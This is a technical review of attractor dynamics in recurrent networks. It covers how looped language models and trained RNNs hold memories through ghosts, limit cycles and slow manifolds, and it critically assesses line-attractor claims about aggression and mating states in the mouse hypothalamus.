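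To analyze the ghosts, Kim reduced the network to the one-variable equation for a saddle-node bifurcation. In the earlier notation, a state that starts at the slowest point needs π/(2√r) loops to escape. At an equal distance on the other side of the bifurcation, the stable point has an eigenvalue of 1 − 2√r. The escape time multiplied by the gap between this eigenvalue and 1 should therefore equal π, whatever the network's weights. The measured product averaged 3.146 across seven networks. Few tests of the ghost equation in trained networks are as precise. However, these networks had states of only 16 to 20 dimensions and a single input token, so the result may not carry over to full language models.

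Ordinary linearization can still describe how a looped network settles on a solution. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied two puzzle-solving networks whose states oscillate slowly as they approach a solution. The Jacobian at the solution accurately predicted how long the oscillation would delay settling, and removing the oscillation near the solution sped up settling without changing the answer. But in one of the networks, suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilized made performance worse. The oscillation seems to help that network earlier on, before the last part of the path, which the Jacobian at the solution describes.

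Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models*, apply the idea of a slow manifold to the whole run. They divide the state into a slow part u and a fast part v, and assume that each loop shrinks the distance between v and its equilibrium for the current u by at least a factor q, which is less than 1. If the equilibrium's movement and the errors of the approximation together add at most d per loop, the distance after R loops is at most

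qᴿ⁻¹e₁ + d(1 − qᴿ⁻¹)/(1 − q)

where e₁ is the distance after the first loop. With q = 0.25 and d = 0.01, the distance eventually falls to 0.013 or less, and knowing u is then almost enough to reconstruct v. In a four-loop model built to have q = 0.25, reconstructing v in this way raised agreement with the full model only from 81.6 to 83.0 percent.

Zhao and Tang also trained a small predictor to skip the middle ten loops of a twelve-loop model. The shortened model ran about five times as fast as the original and predicted text better than the original stopped after two loops. Late states are therefore partly predictable from early ones, as they would be on a slow manifold, but the predictor does not need a slow manifold to work. Measuring the rates of attraction and drift inside the trained model would test for one more directly.

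## Delay tasks: the same behaviour from different dynamics

The networks that sorted requests by intent answered before their activity settled, so their stable points alone could not explain the answers. The same problem arises in delay tasks, where a network receives a stimulus, waits and then responds. Training constrains the output only until the trial ends, so networks that perform equally well during the trial can behave very differently afterwards.

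### Four ways to bridge a delay

In *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) surveyed 1,524 networks of 1,000 tanh units that they had trained on one such task. Each trial presented two noisy signals derived from images of handwritten 0s and 1s, and the network had to output the sum of the two digits. In the simulations they describe, each signal lasted 100 steps and was followed by a 50-step delay. During the delays, two readouts of the activity had to stay constant, but the activity itself could change. For example, if a readout sums two units, one can fall while the other rises by the same amount.

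To find out how each network held the first digit, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped the trial at the end of the first delay and ran the network without input for ten times the length of a trial.

| Where the activity went | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed at a fixed point that represented the stored item | 703 | 46% |
| It moved to a single fixed point, the same for every item | 534 | 35% |
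| It joined a limit cycle | 182 | 12% |
| It reached a fixed point or a limit cycle, depending on the stimulus | 105 | 7% |

The share of networks with each type of dynamics depends on which initial settings Ghazizadeh and Ching tried. Networks that started with strong random feedback from the readouts tended to form a separate fixed point for each item, while those that started with weak feedback formed only shared fixed points and limit cycles.

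Eigenvalues are a misleading guide to how long these networks hold a memory. In the networks with separate fixed points, many units were near their maximum rates during the delay, where the slope of tanh is almost zero. The connections therefore contribute little to the Jacobian, and small disturbances die away quickly, yet these networks keep their memory indefinitely. An example network with a shared fixed point forgets, even though many eigenvalues at that point had real parts close to zero, so activity near it changes slowly in many directions.

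Ghazizadeh and Ching conclude that the forgetful networks hold their memories on slow manifolds leading to the shared fixed point. This is plausible, but the eigenvalues describe only the activity close to that point. The network has to use the memory before the activity gets there, because the activity ends in the same state for every item.

### Why the forgetful networks resisted noise

When Ghazizadeh and Ching lengthened the first delay, the networks with separate fixed points were unaffected, even at five times the trained length. Those with a shared fixed point kept working at up to twice the trained length, but their performance gradually declined beyond that.

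Adding noise to the first stimulus reversed the ranking. The networks with a shared fixed point or a limit cycle tolerated noise with more than ten times the variance of the stimulus, while those with separate fixed points failed under modest noise. Ghazizadeh and Ching traced these failures to the boundaries between basins of attraction, which are sets of states that lead to the same attractor. Noise pushed the state across a boundary, and the network then settled on the wrong item.

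Suppose, for example, that the correct memory is +1, the only other stable state is −1 and the boundary between their basins is 0. If noise leaves the state at 0.6, the network returns to +1. If noise leaves it at −0.1, the network moves to −1, and the error grows from 1.1 to 2. On a slow manifold without competing attractors, the state would stay near 0.6 or −0.1 for the length of the delay. Separate fixed points therefore remove small errors but enlarge large ones. Since these networks failed under modest noise, their boundaries probably lay close to the activity's usual paths.

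The advantage of the forgetful networks may not extend to noise that arises inside the network. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that must reproduce a number after a delay, with no constraint on the output at any other time. One solution is a single pattern that sustains itself, much like a line attractor. Another passes the signal along a chain of units and amplifies it at each link, so most of the activity comes just before the response. The chain uses less activity in total but needs larger weights and is more sensitive to internal noise. If each of ten links doubles the signal, the chain can start at about a thousandth of the final activity, but noise in the first unit also grows about a thousandfold.

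These results are compatible because both kinds of memory are transient but need not be equally robust. The forgetful networks in the 2021 survey had no competing attractors to turn a noisy stimulus into a lasting error, whereas the chains amplify their own noise.

### Slow points or a limit cycle

In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained about 80,000 networks, most of them on a task with two possible cues. A network of 100 tanh units received one cue for 30 milliseconds, waited for up to 400 milliseconds and then had to switch on the matching output for 50 milliseconds. The successful networks used two main mechanisms. Some drifted through a region of slow points, as in a ghost. Others followed a limit cycle too slow to repeat during the trial. In both cases, the units became active one after another in a similar sequence.

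Two small models show how the mechanisms can agree during a trial and then part. One is the one-variable ghost network of Dinc and colleagues, dx/dt = r + x², whose output switches on once x is large. The other is a limit cycle on which

x(t) = sin(2πrt)

and the output is on whenever x is negative. Suppose the task requires a delay of 100 time units and then a response of 100. The ghost solves it with r ≈ 0.00025 and the cycle with r = 0.005. Both outputs are off until t = 100 and on until t = 200. The cycle's output then switches off, comes back on at t = 300 and continues to alternate, while the ghost's output stays on.

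Kurtkaya and colleagues had trouble telling the mechanisms apart when they looked only at activity during the trial, so they ran each trained network for nine further trial lengths and compared its activity at different times. If most of the variation in these comparisons was at high frequencies, they classified the network as a limit cycle, and otherwise as a slow-point manifold. A cycle with a period much longer than the extended run could be mistaken for slow points, and an oscillation that died away very slowly could be mistaken for a limit cycle.

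### What decides between them

Networks trained at high learning rates tended to form limit cycles, while those trained at low rates tended to form slow points. Kurtkaya and colleagues show three examples with a delay of 160 milliseconds, in which one network failed to learn at a rate of 1, another formed a limit cycle at 0.01 and a third formed slow points at 0.001. The learning rate does not determine the outcome by itself. With a delay of 180 milliseconds and a rate of 0.1, two networks differed only in their random seeds, but one failed to learn and the other formed a limit cycle. A network can also change mechanism while it learns. One had a line of slow points after 40,000 passes through the task and a limit cycle after 130,000.

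The two small models suggest why the learning rate matters. Each has a no-learning zone, in which the output never comes on and training stalls. Let T be the delay and R the length of the response window, and average the error over each period separately. The limit cycle has the correct timing at r = 1/(2T), and its no-learning zone begins just below, at 1/(2(T + R)). When the delay is much longer than the response window, the gap between these values is about R/(2T²). The slope of the error just above the correct value is 2T. An update can therefore jump the gap in one step if the learning rate exceeds

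α* ≈ (R/(2T²)) / (2T) = R/(4T³)

The same calculation for the ghost gives a fifth power of T instead of a third.

| | Ghost | Limit cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Critical rate when R = T | 3π⁴/(32T⁴) | 1/(24T²) |
| Critical rate when T is much longer than R | π⁴R/(4T⁵) | R/(4T³) |
| Effect of doubling a long delay | 32 times lower | 8 times lower |
| Exponent measured in trained networks | 4.05 ± 0.10 | 2.72 ± 0.07 |

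As the delay grows, the critical learning rate falls much faster for ghosts than for limit cycles. At a fixed learning rate, slow points should therefore disappear first, then limit cycles, and at still longer delays neither should work. Kurtkaya and colleagues found this order in their trained networks. Only the powers of T carry over from the small models, because r means something different in each model and does not correspond to a single weight in a trained network.

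The measured exponents lie within the predicted ranges, 4 to 5 for ghosts and 2 to 3 for limit cycles, but these ranges are wide and the fits cover delays that differ by only about a factor of ten. Slow points also became rare beyond about 100 milliseconds, so their exponent was fitted over an even shorter range. In an earlier preprint based on more than 35,000 networks, Kurtkaya and colleagues reported an exponent of 2.40 instead of 2.72 for the limit beyond which learning fails. They had estimated the longest learnable delay differently, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the quoted error of 0.07.

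A control experiment supports the link with memory more directly. Kurtkaya and colleagues removed the delay and varied the length of the response instead. The critical learning rate hardly depended on this length, with an exponent of only 0.38.

When the output had to return to zero for 50 milliseconds after the response, at the end of the trial, slow-point solutions disappeared and every successful network used a limit cycle. In the ghost model, the output stays on once the state has left the bottleneck, so the model fails this version of the task. A cycle brings the state back and switches the output off without any further mechanism. But the task does not require a cycle, since the activity could also return to a resting state and stay there. The result shows which solution training tends to find, and that a detail of the experiment can change that solution.

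### Success with no attractor at all

A network can also pass a memory test while its activity is fading. Brownell (2026), in *Learning discrete successor transitions in continuous attractor networks*, trained networks to represent the digits 0 to 9 as localized bumps of activity, arranged either around a ring or along a folded line. The networks then had to move from each digit to the next, with 0 following 9, and stay there. When Brownell scored them over 40 steps, both arrangements reached 100 percent accuracy. But the folded-line networks produced only a burst of activity at the correct digit, and that activity faded once the input stopped.

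Brownell then ran trials of 120 steps and scored only the late part. The ring still reached 100 percent, but the folded line reached at most 88 percent, with most errors at the step from 9 to 0, which lie at opposite ends of the line. Longer trials alone were not enough, because an early burst still raises a score averaged over the whole trial.

Brownell tuned the networks separately for the short and long trials, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer running times. The study also covers only one small artificial task. The networks learned by local rules, so the experiments do not support Brownell's broader claim that such shortcuts are the default outcome of gradient descent.

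*Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) reports a related effect, in which a network that stores many patterns can briefly recall one even after its stable state has vanished, because a slow region remains nearby. A test that accepts brief recall would therefore overestimate how many patterns have attractors.

Even tasks that networks usually solve with fixed points can have other solutions. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) first trained ordinary networks on several tasks, including the three-bit memory task and a version of the context-dependent task from the monkey experiments. On the context-dependent task, all the ordinary networks formed a line of approximate fixed points in each context, whatever their random seed or initial weights. Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks, penalizing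 them when a linear map could predict an ordinary network's activity from theirs.

The new networks still solved the tasks, but they stored the information in activity that kept changing. On the context-dependent task they oscillated, and their fixed points were unstable and away from the paths that carried the running total. Finding the same line attractor in dozens of trained networks is therefore weak evidence that the task requires one, since the training method may favour it. In the linear recall task, Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent from small weights produces the self-sustaining pattern rather than the chain.

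### What a trial leaves open

Recordings from a trial cover only the states the network visits, but its long-run behaviour may depend on states it has not yet reached. Suppose that two networks each move an angle θ from 0 at 0.01 radians per time unit, and that a trial lasts 200 time units, so θ reaches 2 radians as the trial ends. Beyond that point, the first network continues around the circle at the same speed, while the second slows down and stops at 3 radians. The first has a limit cycle and the second a stable fixed point, but any number of undisturbed trials would give identical data for both.

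Running the network for longer separates the two. By t = 400, the first has reached 4 radians and the second is at about 2.9. This is the most direct test for an artificial network, and Ságodi and colleagues used it to find where their ring networks eventually settled. It can't prove that a state is permanent, because a slow enough ghost looks like a fixed point in any finite run. The test is much harder to apply in an animal, because new inputs arrive after the trial. Kurtkaya and colleagues add that the functional connections in the brain may reorganize during a single trial.

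Experimenters can more easily vary the delay. If performance stays the same on unexpectedly long delays, separate stable states are a good explanation, whereas a gradual decline suggests a slow manifold or another fading memory. The long delays have to be rare and introduced only after the network or animal has learned the task, because training on them could produce a different mechanism, just as the short waiting period did. The test also needs a signal that ends the delay, such as the second stimulus in the digit task. A network that times its own response will respond at the usual moment, so it is more useful to check whether it later responds again.

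Perturbations can reveal future states within the trial itself. If a push at t = 100 moves θ from 1 to 3 radians, the first network in the example reaches 4 by the end of the trial, while the second stays at 3. A small push would not distinguish the networks, because they respond identically until θ passes 2. The direction of the push also matters. In the networks that used little activity, Qian and Pehlevan found that the patterns with the largest variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output, so pushing only along the largest-variance patterns could miss the ones that carry the memory.

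A network's behaviour over a 50-step delay is enough to explain how it answers correctly afterwards. Its state after 5,000 steps may be a side effect that training never selected. But attractors can still affect a trial of normal length even if the activity does not reach them. In the digit task, noise caused errors because competing basins were nearby, whether or not the activity had time to settle in one. The long-run dynamics also matter between trials if nothing resets the network. A single stable fixed point returns it to the same starting state after a long enough pause, whereas a limit cycle leaves it at a phase that depends on the pause's length.

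## A line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus

Claims about attractors in the brain usually start from a model fitted to recordings, because researchers do not know the brain's equations. They also cannot switch off a mouse's inputs after a trial and let its brain run on, as they can with an artificial network. The most thoroughly tested recent claim based on a fitted model concerns aggression.

The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, controls innate behaviours such as mating and fighting. Its ventromedial region has a ventrolateral part (VMHvl) containing neurons with an oestrogen receptor called Esr1. Stimulating these neurons makes male mice attack, and silencing them prevents attacks, yet few of them are active specifically during attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked for a signal of aggression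 in the neurons' combined activity. They found a slow pattern of activity that rises as a fight escalates, and interpreted it as a leaky approximation to a line attractor.

### Fitting linear dynamics to recordings

Their model is a recurrent switching linear dynamical system. It explains the activity y of the recorded neurons through a few hidden variables x and a discrete state z, which selects one of several linear systems:

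xₜ = A_z xₜ₋₁ + V_z uₜ + b_z + noise

yₜ = Cxₜ + d + noise

The matrix A_z carries the hidden variables from one time step to the next, and b_z adds a constant drift. The input u consists of the distance between the two mice and the angle at which the resident faces the intruder. C holds the weight of each hidden variable in each neuron's activity. The discrete state can change at every step, with probabilities

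P(zₜ₊₁ = k) ∝ exp(R_k xₜ + W_k uₜ + r_k)

The model is "recurrent" because these probabilities depend on x. For a given input, this dependence divides the space of hidden variables into regions with soft boundaries, and each region has its own linear system.

An eigenvalue λ of A_z gives a time constant of |1/ln|λ|| steps, as in the networks that process reviews, so again the time constant doesn't distinguish decay from growth. At 10 steps per second, an eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a time constant of about 100 seconds.

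Nair and colleagues also define a line-attractor score,

log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants. A score of 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts twice as long as the next. Their methods section expects a score above 1 for a line attractor, but the main text accepts any score above 0. That is a very weak test, because the score is positive whenever the two time constants differ at all. It also ignores absolute duration, so time constants of 2 seconds and 1 second score the same as 200 and 100. A plane attractor with two equally slow directions scores 0.

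The fit assumes that the dynamics within each discrete state are linear. A_z is the matrix that best predicts the next step across all the activity assigned to one state. It is not a Jacobian, because there are no known equations to differentiate, so the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not connect its eigenvalues to the dynamics of the brain.

The assumption also limits the dynamics that the fitted model can represent. With constant input, each linear system has at most one isolated fixed point, so a model with four discrete states cannot represent a chain of ten stable points. A fit to noisy data is also unlikely to produce an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which an exact line attractor requires. Nair and colleagues obtained their line by finding slow points in the fitted flow and joining them.

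### A slow pattern that follows aggression

The recordings came from earlier experiments in which a male mouse met intruders in its home cage. A miniature microscope on the mouse's head measured the fluorescence of a calcium sensor, which brightens when neurons are active. For each of six mice, Nair and colleagues chose the smallest model that captured 90 percent of the variance. These models had seven or eight hidden variables and three or four discrete states.

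Attacks were most likely in one of these states. This state lasted about 80 seconds at a time, while a bout of attack lasted about 5. One of its dimensions had a much longer time constant than the rest, above 50 seconds according to the paper's abstract and above 100 according to its main text. About a fifth of the neurons contributed to this dimension. On a scale from 0 to 1, activity along it averaged 0.30 while the resident sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attack. A threshold set in one mouse also separated these behaviours in the others, which would be unlikely if the signal were a random slow drift.

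Some of the results support a line attractor more directly. After the intruder left, activity decayed over tens of seconds. When a second intruder arrived, activity jumped away from the line, then returned close to where it had been. Models without the distance and angle inputs had similar time constants. The method also does not show a slow dimension in every brain region. In the medial preoptic area, a nearby region involved in mating, it showed faster patterns that rotated as the animal moved from one behaviour to the next.

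Mice with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77 across 14 mice). This may mean that the dynamics of the VMHvl make some mice more aggressive. But a mouse that attacks more may also receive more sustained input, which could lengthen the fitted time constant even if the VMHvl's own dynamics were no slower. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that only directly perturbing the neurons can show whether the slow dynamics arise in the VMHvl.

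### Female mating and neuropeptides

In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in VMHvl neurons that control female sexual receptivity. In 15 mice, the longest time constant averaged 111 seconds and the second longest averaged 25 seconds. Activity along the slow dimension rose over successive bouts of mating, peaked just before the male ejaculated and then dropped.

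Liu and colleagues interrupted mating by using light to activate neurons that put the male into a defensive state for one to five minutes. The female's activity stayed elevated for minutes. With a time constant of 111 seconds, 58 percent would remain after one minute but only 7 percent after five, so the longest interruptions are the most informative. The male was still present during these, however, and could have supplied some input, so even they are not a clean test. When Liu and colleagues modelled the slow dimension separately, with the male's behaviour as an input, they estimated a time constant above 200 seconds. The estimate therefore depends considerably on the model and its inputs.

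The slow dimension also appeared and disappeared with the reproductive cycle. In four females whose neurons were tracked across days, the line-attractor score averaged 1.9 on receptive days and 0.05 on unreceptive days. Removing the ovaries abolished the slow dynamics, and hormone injections restored them.

Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues, in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, examined the chemistry behind the male pattern. Neuropeptides are signalling molecules that typically act more slowly than ordinary neurotransmitters. The team used gene editing to disable the receptors for two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin, in the Esr1 neurons of adult mice. The mice attacked less, persistent activity fell and the line-attractor dynamics disappeared. This is good evidence that the slow activity depends on neuropeptides, but fewer attacks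 may also mean less input to the neurons, which could explain part of the change.

### Stimulating five neurons at a time

The microscope needed to stimulate individual neurons requires the mouse's head to stay still, so the mouse cannot fight. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) had mice watch fights instead. In freely moving mice that both fought and watched fights, about 70 percent of the neurons contributing to the slow dimension were the same during both activities.

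The head-fixed mice watched through a perforated panel as an aggressive male attacked two intruders in turn. Vinograd and colleagues fitted a model with two hidden variables, a slow one, x₁, and a fast one, x₂. They then removed the other mice. For each stimulation experiment, they picked the five neurons that contributed most to one of the variables and responded reliably to light, and stimulated them with focused laser beams. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. (The main text gives the rate within a pulse as 20 flashes per second and the methods section gives 10.)

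In eight mice, stimulating x₁ neurons raised activity along the slow dimension to a higher peak with each pulse up to the third, after which it stopped building up. Activity fell slowly between pulses but stayed above its original level. In seven mice, stimulating x₂ neurons produced a response that faded before the next pulse and did not build up. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither variable did not move activity along either dimension.

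Vinograd and colleagues also stimulated x₂ neurons after x₁ pulses had raised activity along the slow dimension. The state moved away from the attractor and then returned to the level that the x₁ pulses had reached, not to the original baseline. Stimulation of x₁ neurons is called on-manifold because it moves the state along the attractor, and stimulation of x₂ neurons is called off-manifold.

The choice of neurons did not guarantee these results. The weights in C describe which neurons are active when the slow variable is high, but the lasting effect of a pulse depends on the left eigenvector, called the selection vector in the decision network. The two can differ greatly, so a pulse to x₂ neurons could have left a lasting trace in x₁, but in the experiment any such trace was small.

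This is a weaker test of attraction towards a line, because two separate groups of neurons, one slow and one fast, would give the same result. A stronger test would excite some x₁ neurons and silence others so that their effects on x₁ cancelled. On a line attractor, this pattern would disappear quickly even though it involves the neurons that hold the memory. Liu and colleagues inhibited the VMHvl network more broadly in three females, and activity left the line and returned to it, but they did not target such a pattern.

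To look for connections, Vinograd and colleagues stimulated single neurons. When they stimulated an x₁ neuron, other x₁ neurons responded with activity that faded slowly, even when the analysis excluded all neurons within 50 micrometres of the stimulated one to avoid effects of stray light. In about 36 percent of x₁ pairs, the effect was stronger than the strongest effect of any x₁ neuron on an x₂ neuron. x₂ neurons may have some effect on x₁ neurons, because x₁ activity rose gradually when single x₂ neurons received repeated pulses. Vinograd and colleagues call this rise not significant in the text, but one of the comparisons in the figure legend has P = 0.03.

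Mice whose x₁ neurons responded more strongly to stimulation also had longer time constants while watching fights (r² = 0.87 across eight mice). Vinograd and colleagues take this as evidence that connections between neurons make the attractor stable. But they measured the response as the area under the activity curve, which is larger if activity fades more slowly. The correlation is therefore useful evidence that slow decay during fights goes with slow decay after stimulation, but it doesn't necessarily show that stronger connections cause the slow decay.

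### Slow transmission instead of precise tuning

Vinograd and colleagues simulated 1,000 spiking neurons, 200 of which formed a subnetwork that stood for the x₁ neurons. If each spike produces a synaptic signal with time constant τ_s, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, the time constant of the network is

T = τ_s/|1 − λ|

This is the tuning rule from the two-unit network, with λ in place of w. In mice, T was about 50 to 200 seconds. To match that range, λ must lie between 0.998 and 0.9995 if τ_s is 0.1 seconds, but can lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9 if τ_s is 20 seconds.

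The density of connections shows what this means for the circuit. The average weight in the subnetwork was 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. If each neuron receives input from a fraction σ of the 200, the largest eigenvalue of the subnetwork on its own is roughly

λ ≈ 200 × 0.035σ ≈ 7σ

With slow synapses, densities from about 8.5 to 12.7 percent give the right time constants, close to the 8 to 12 percent that Vinograd and colleagues found. With fast synapses, the acceptable range is near 14.1 percent and only about 0.02 percentage points wide.

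At the measured density of 36 percent, λ would be about 2.5 and activity would grow out of control, so the simulation also needed strong, fast inhibition. With that inhibition, it added up pulses much as the mice did when synapses were slow, but not when they were fast. This makes slow transmission plausible, and the gene-editing results support it too. But the 20-second value comes from the simulation, not from a measurement of peptide signals, and other slow processes could also reduce the need for precise tuning, as delayed feedback does in models of eye-position memory.

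Slow transmission also makes the build-up weaker evidence of feedback. Even if the neurons did not sustain one another at all (λ = 0), a 20-second signal would retain 37 percent of its strength when the next pulse arrived. The second and third peaks would be 1.37 and 1.50 times as high as the first. Some build-up can therefore occur without an attractor, so the important question is whether activity outlasts the peptide signal.

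### False line attractors from unrecorded neurons

A network can also appear to have a line attractor because the recording misses most of its neurons. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues demonstrated this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* with two simulated networks that add up an input. One was a line attractor, and the other was a chain in which each pattern of activity excites the next. No pattern in the chain sustains itself, so every eigenvalue of the chain's connection matrix is zero, but a chain of D patterns can hold a memory for up to about D times a single neuron's time constant.

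They recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a line-attractor score above 6, meaning the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The false attractor scored much higher than the average of 1.9 in receptive female mice, so a high score is not enough to tell a line attractor from a chain.

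The error is easiest to understand in a chain driven by noise. Suppose we record only the last d neurons, so the first of them receives its input from an unrecorded neuron. In a long chain, that input changes slowly and closely resembles the receiving neuron's own activity. The fit therefore replaces the missing input with a connection from the receiving neuron to itself. As the chain gets longer, the strength of this false connection approaches 1, which produces an eigenvalue near 1 and an apparent line attractor.

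The bias arises in networks where activity patterns drive one another in a preferred direction. In one such network, whose connections had rank two and whose eigenvalues were all zero, a fit to 5 percent of the neurons again produced a false line attractor. Qian and colleagues prove that, in long recordings of linear networks with symmetric connections, missing neurons do not make the longest time constant look longer than it is. Fits also correctly recover approximate line attractors with such connections. In nonlinear networks, the fits sometimes contained limit cycles or extra fixed points that the networks did not have.

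This risk remains even when different fitting methods agree. Liu and colleagues concluded that the line attractor was not an artefact of the switching model because they found the same arrangement of fixed points in a recurrent network fitted with a different algorithm, FORCE. But FORCE was among the methods that produced false limit cycles in the tests by Qian and colleagues. Choosing the smallest model that explains most of the variance, as Nair and colleagues did, adds to the bias, because a model with few variables cannot reproduce a long chain and needs an eigenvalue near 1 instead.

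More recent simulations point to related problems. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that recording from a very sparse sample of neurons can badly distort the picture of the hidden dynamics, even when the equations are known. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), a model fitted to a simulated zebrafish largely failed to capture the input from one group of neurons to another and replaced it with false recurrent dynamics in the receiving group. Specifying which connections between the groups could exist, but not their strengths, corrected the error.

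### Which explanations the stimulation excludes

Slow input from outside the VMHvl could explain the recordings made during fights. If a smell fades over 100 seconds, the activity of a neuron that tracks it will fade just as slowly, even if the neuron responds within a second, and a model that omits the smell will have an eigenvalue near 1. Slow input cannot explain the stimulation results, because the other mice had gone, the observer was in darkness, and activity built up in response to pulses that the researchers controlled.

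The calcium sensor does not explain the slow dynamics well either. It blurs fast changes in activity, but x₂ neurons with the same sensor returned to baseline between pulses. In freely moving mice, spontaneous signals in x₁ and x₂ neurons also decayed at similar rates before any encounter. In females, the slow dynamics disappeared on unreceptive days, even though the neurons and the sensor were the same.

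The experiment does not show that the slow activity arises entirely within the VMHvl. Activity could travel from the stimulated neurons to another brain region and back, and the connections between x₁ neurons could be indirect. Blocking the return path during stimulation would test this. The experiment also does not fully exclude slow processes inside individual neurons. Activity built up in x₁ neurons that received no light, but the stimulated neurons could have driven them if they kept firing by themselves. Silencing the stimulated neurons just after a pulse would show whether the rest of the population can maintain the activity.

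A chain of unrecorded neurons is harder to exclude. A chain can also add up pulses, and activity pushed in a direction that does not feed it would fade quickly. In a simple chain, the neurons that respond to a pulse should become active one after another, and stimulating a later neuron should not excite an earlier one. Averages over the x₁ population could hide such a sequence. In females, Liu and colleagues found that different neurons in the slow dimension peaked at different times during mating, which could reflect a chain or changing inputs. If each link of the chain is a pattern spread over many neurons, stimulating single neurons may not reveal the order of the links. Qian and colleagues consider it an open question how precisely stimulation must target a pattern to distinguish a chain from a line attractor.

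### A line, a leak or a ghost?

The pulses can also help determine what kind of slow dynamics the circuit has. Suppose each pulse adds 1 unit of activity and the pulses come 20 seconds apart. The table gives the activity in four idealized systems just after each pulse and 200 seconds after the last one.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | 200 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, unlimited line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
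| Leak with a time constant of 100 seconds | 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Leak with a time constant of 25 seconds | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Chain that holds each pulse for 50 seconds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Vinograd and colleagues suggest that activity stopped building up after the third pulse because the line has an end. A leak with a time constant of 25 seconds, or a short chain, would have the same effect. With a 100-second time constant and no end to the line, activity would still increase clearly at the fourth pulse. They also report that activity seemed to decay faster after the second intruder left than after the first, and that the stimulation results resembled the faster decay. The circuit may therefore have been leakier during stimulation than the time constant from the whole session suggests.

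The gradual decay after intruders leave argues against an exact line, as Nair and colleagues accept. Distinguishing a leak towards one fixed point from a ghost is more difficult. Let η be the activity above its resting level. A leak with a time constant of 100 seconds obeys dη/dt = −0.01η. For comparison, take a ghost halfway down:

dη/dt = −0.004 − 0.024(η − ½)²

and assume that activity stops when it reaches the resting level, η = 0. Both systems start at η = 1 with the same speed. After 20 seconds, the leak has fallen to 0.82 and the ghost to 0.84, a difference that would be very hard to see in averaged calcium signals. After 100 seconds, they are at 0.37 and 0.46. The ghost reaches the resting level after about 181 seconds, when the leak still has 16 percent of its activity.

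The intervals between pulses are therefore too short to separate the two. A better test would raise activity to several levels, stop the stimulation and follow the decay for several minutes. Plotting the speed of decay against the level of activity, as researchers do for eye position, would give a straight line for a leak. For a ghost, the speed would be lowest partway down, and for a chain, it would depend on both the level and the time since each pulse. Nair has made the calcium recordings and hidden variables from the stimulation study public. The recordings are the better starting point because the hidden variables were fitted assuming linear dynamics.

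New methods may also make better use of stimulation. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) includes the interventions in the fitted model and gives conditions under which the data determine the hidden dynamics up to an affine transformation. Such a transformation can shift, stretch or rotate the hidden variables, but it does not change the eigenvalues at a fixed point. However, one condition is that different hidden states produce different recorded activity, which may not hold if important neurons are missing from the recording. *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (2026) studies how to choose informative stimulation in networks whose activity patterns drive one another, including in simulations where only some of the neurons are recorded.

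*The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), a review by the research group behind the hypothalamus studies, proposes that approximate line attractors may encode how intense an emotional state is and how long it lasts. This is more cautious than Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain*, which calls the stimulation study the first direct experimental evidence of line attractor dynamics in a mammalian brain. The stimulation study provides strong evidence that x₁ neurons can hold and add up activity for tens of seconds. The qualifier "approximate" is needed because the same evidence is compatible with a leak or a ghost. A sufficiently long chain could also produce it without any attractor. Stimulating the x₁ neurons produced no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, so the experiment does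 not show that moving activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

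## Methods for paths far from any fixed point

The Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that Luke Darlow and colleagues introduced in 2025, classifies an image over 50 internal steps. It extracts features from the image once, then at each step selects which features to attend to, updates the activity of its 4,096 neurons, and updates a record of which neurons have been active together. It computes its answer from that record. Its equations are known exactly, unlike those of a mouse's hypothalamus, but its activity never settles at a fixed point.

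Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, froze everything that feeds into a tick except the neurons' current activity, then repeated the tick until the activity stopped changing. This produced a fixed point for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. Another 3,456 runs from other starting states always reached the same fixed point for the same image and tick. But in the running network, the memory changes at every tick, so the fixed point moves. On average, the state was 41.4 units from the current tick's fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous tick's.

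A simple calculation gives similar distances. Suppose the fixed point moves a distance v per tick in a straight line, and each update leaves a fraction ρ of the distance between the state and its target. The distance to the current fixed point then settles at

v/(1 − ρ)

and the distance to the previous one at ρ times that. Hannagan's median values, v = 37 and ρ = 0.11, give 42 and 4.6. The match is only rough, because the real fixed points follow a curve. For slow memories the lag would be much larger. With ρ = 0.99, the state would trail its target by 100 ticks' worth of movement, so the fixed point for the current input would say little about where the state is.

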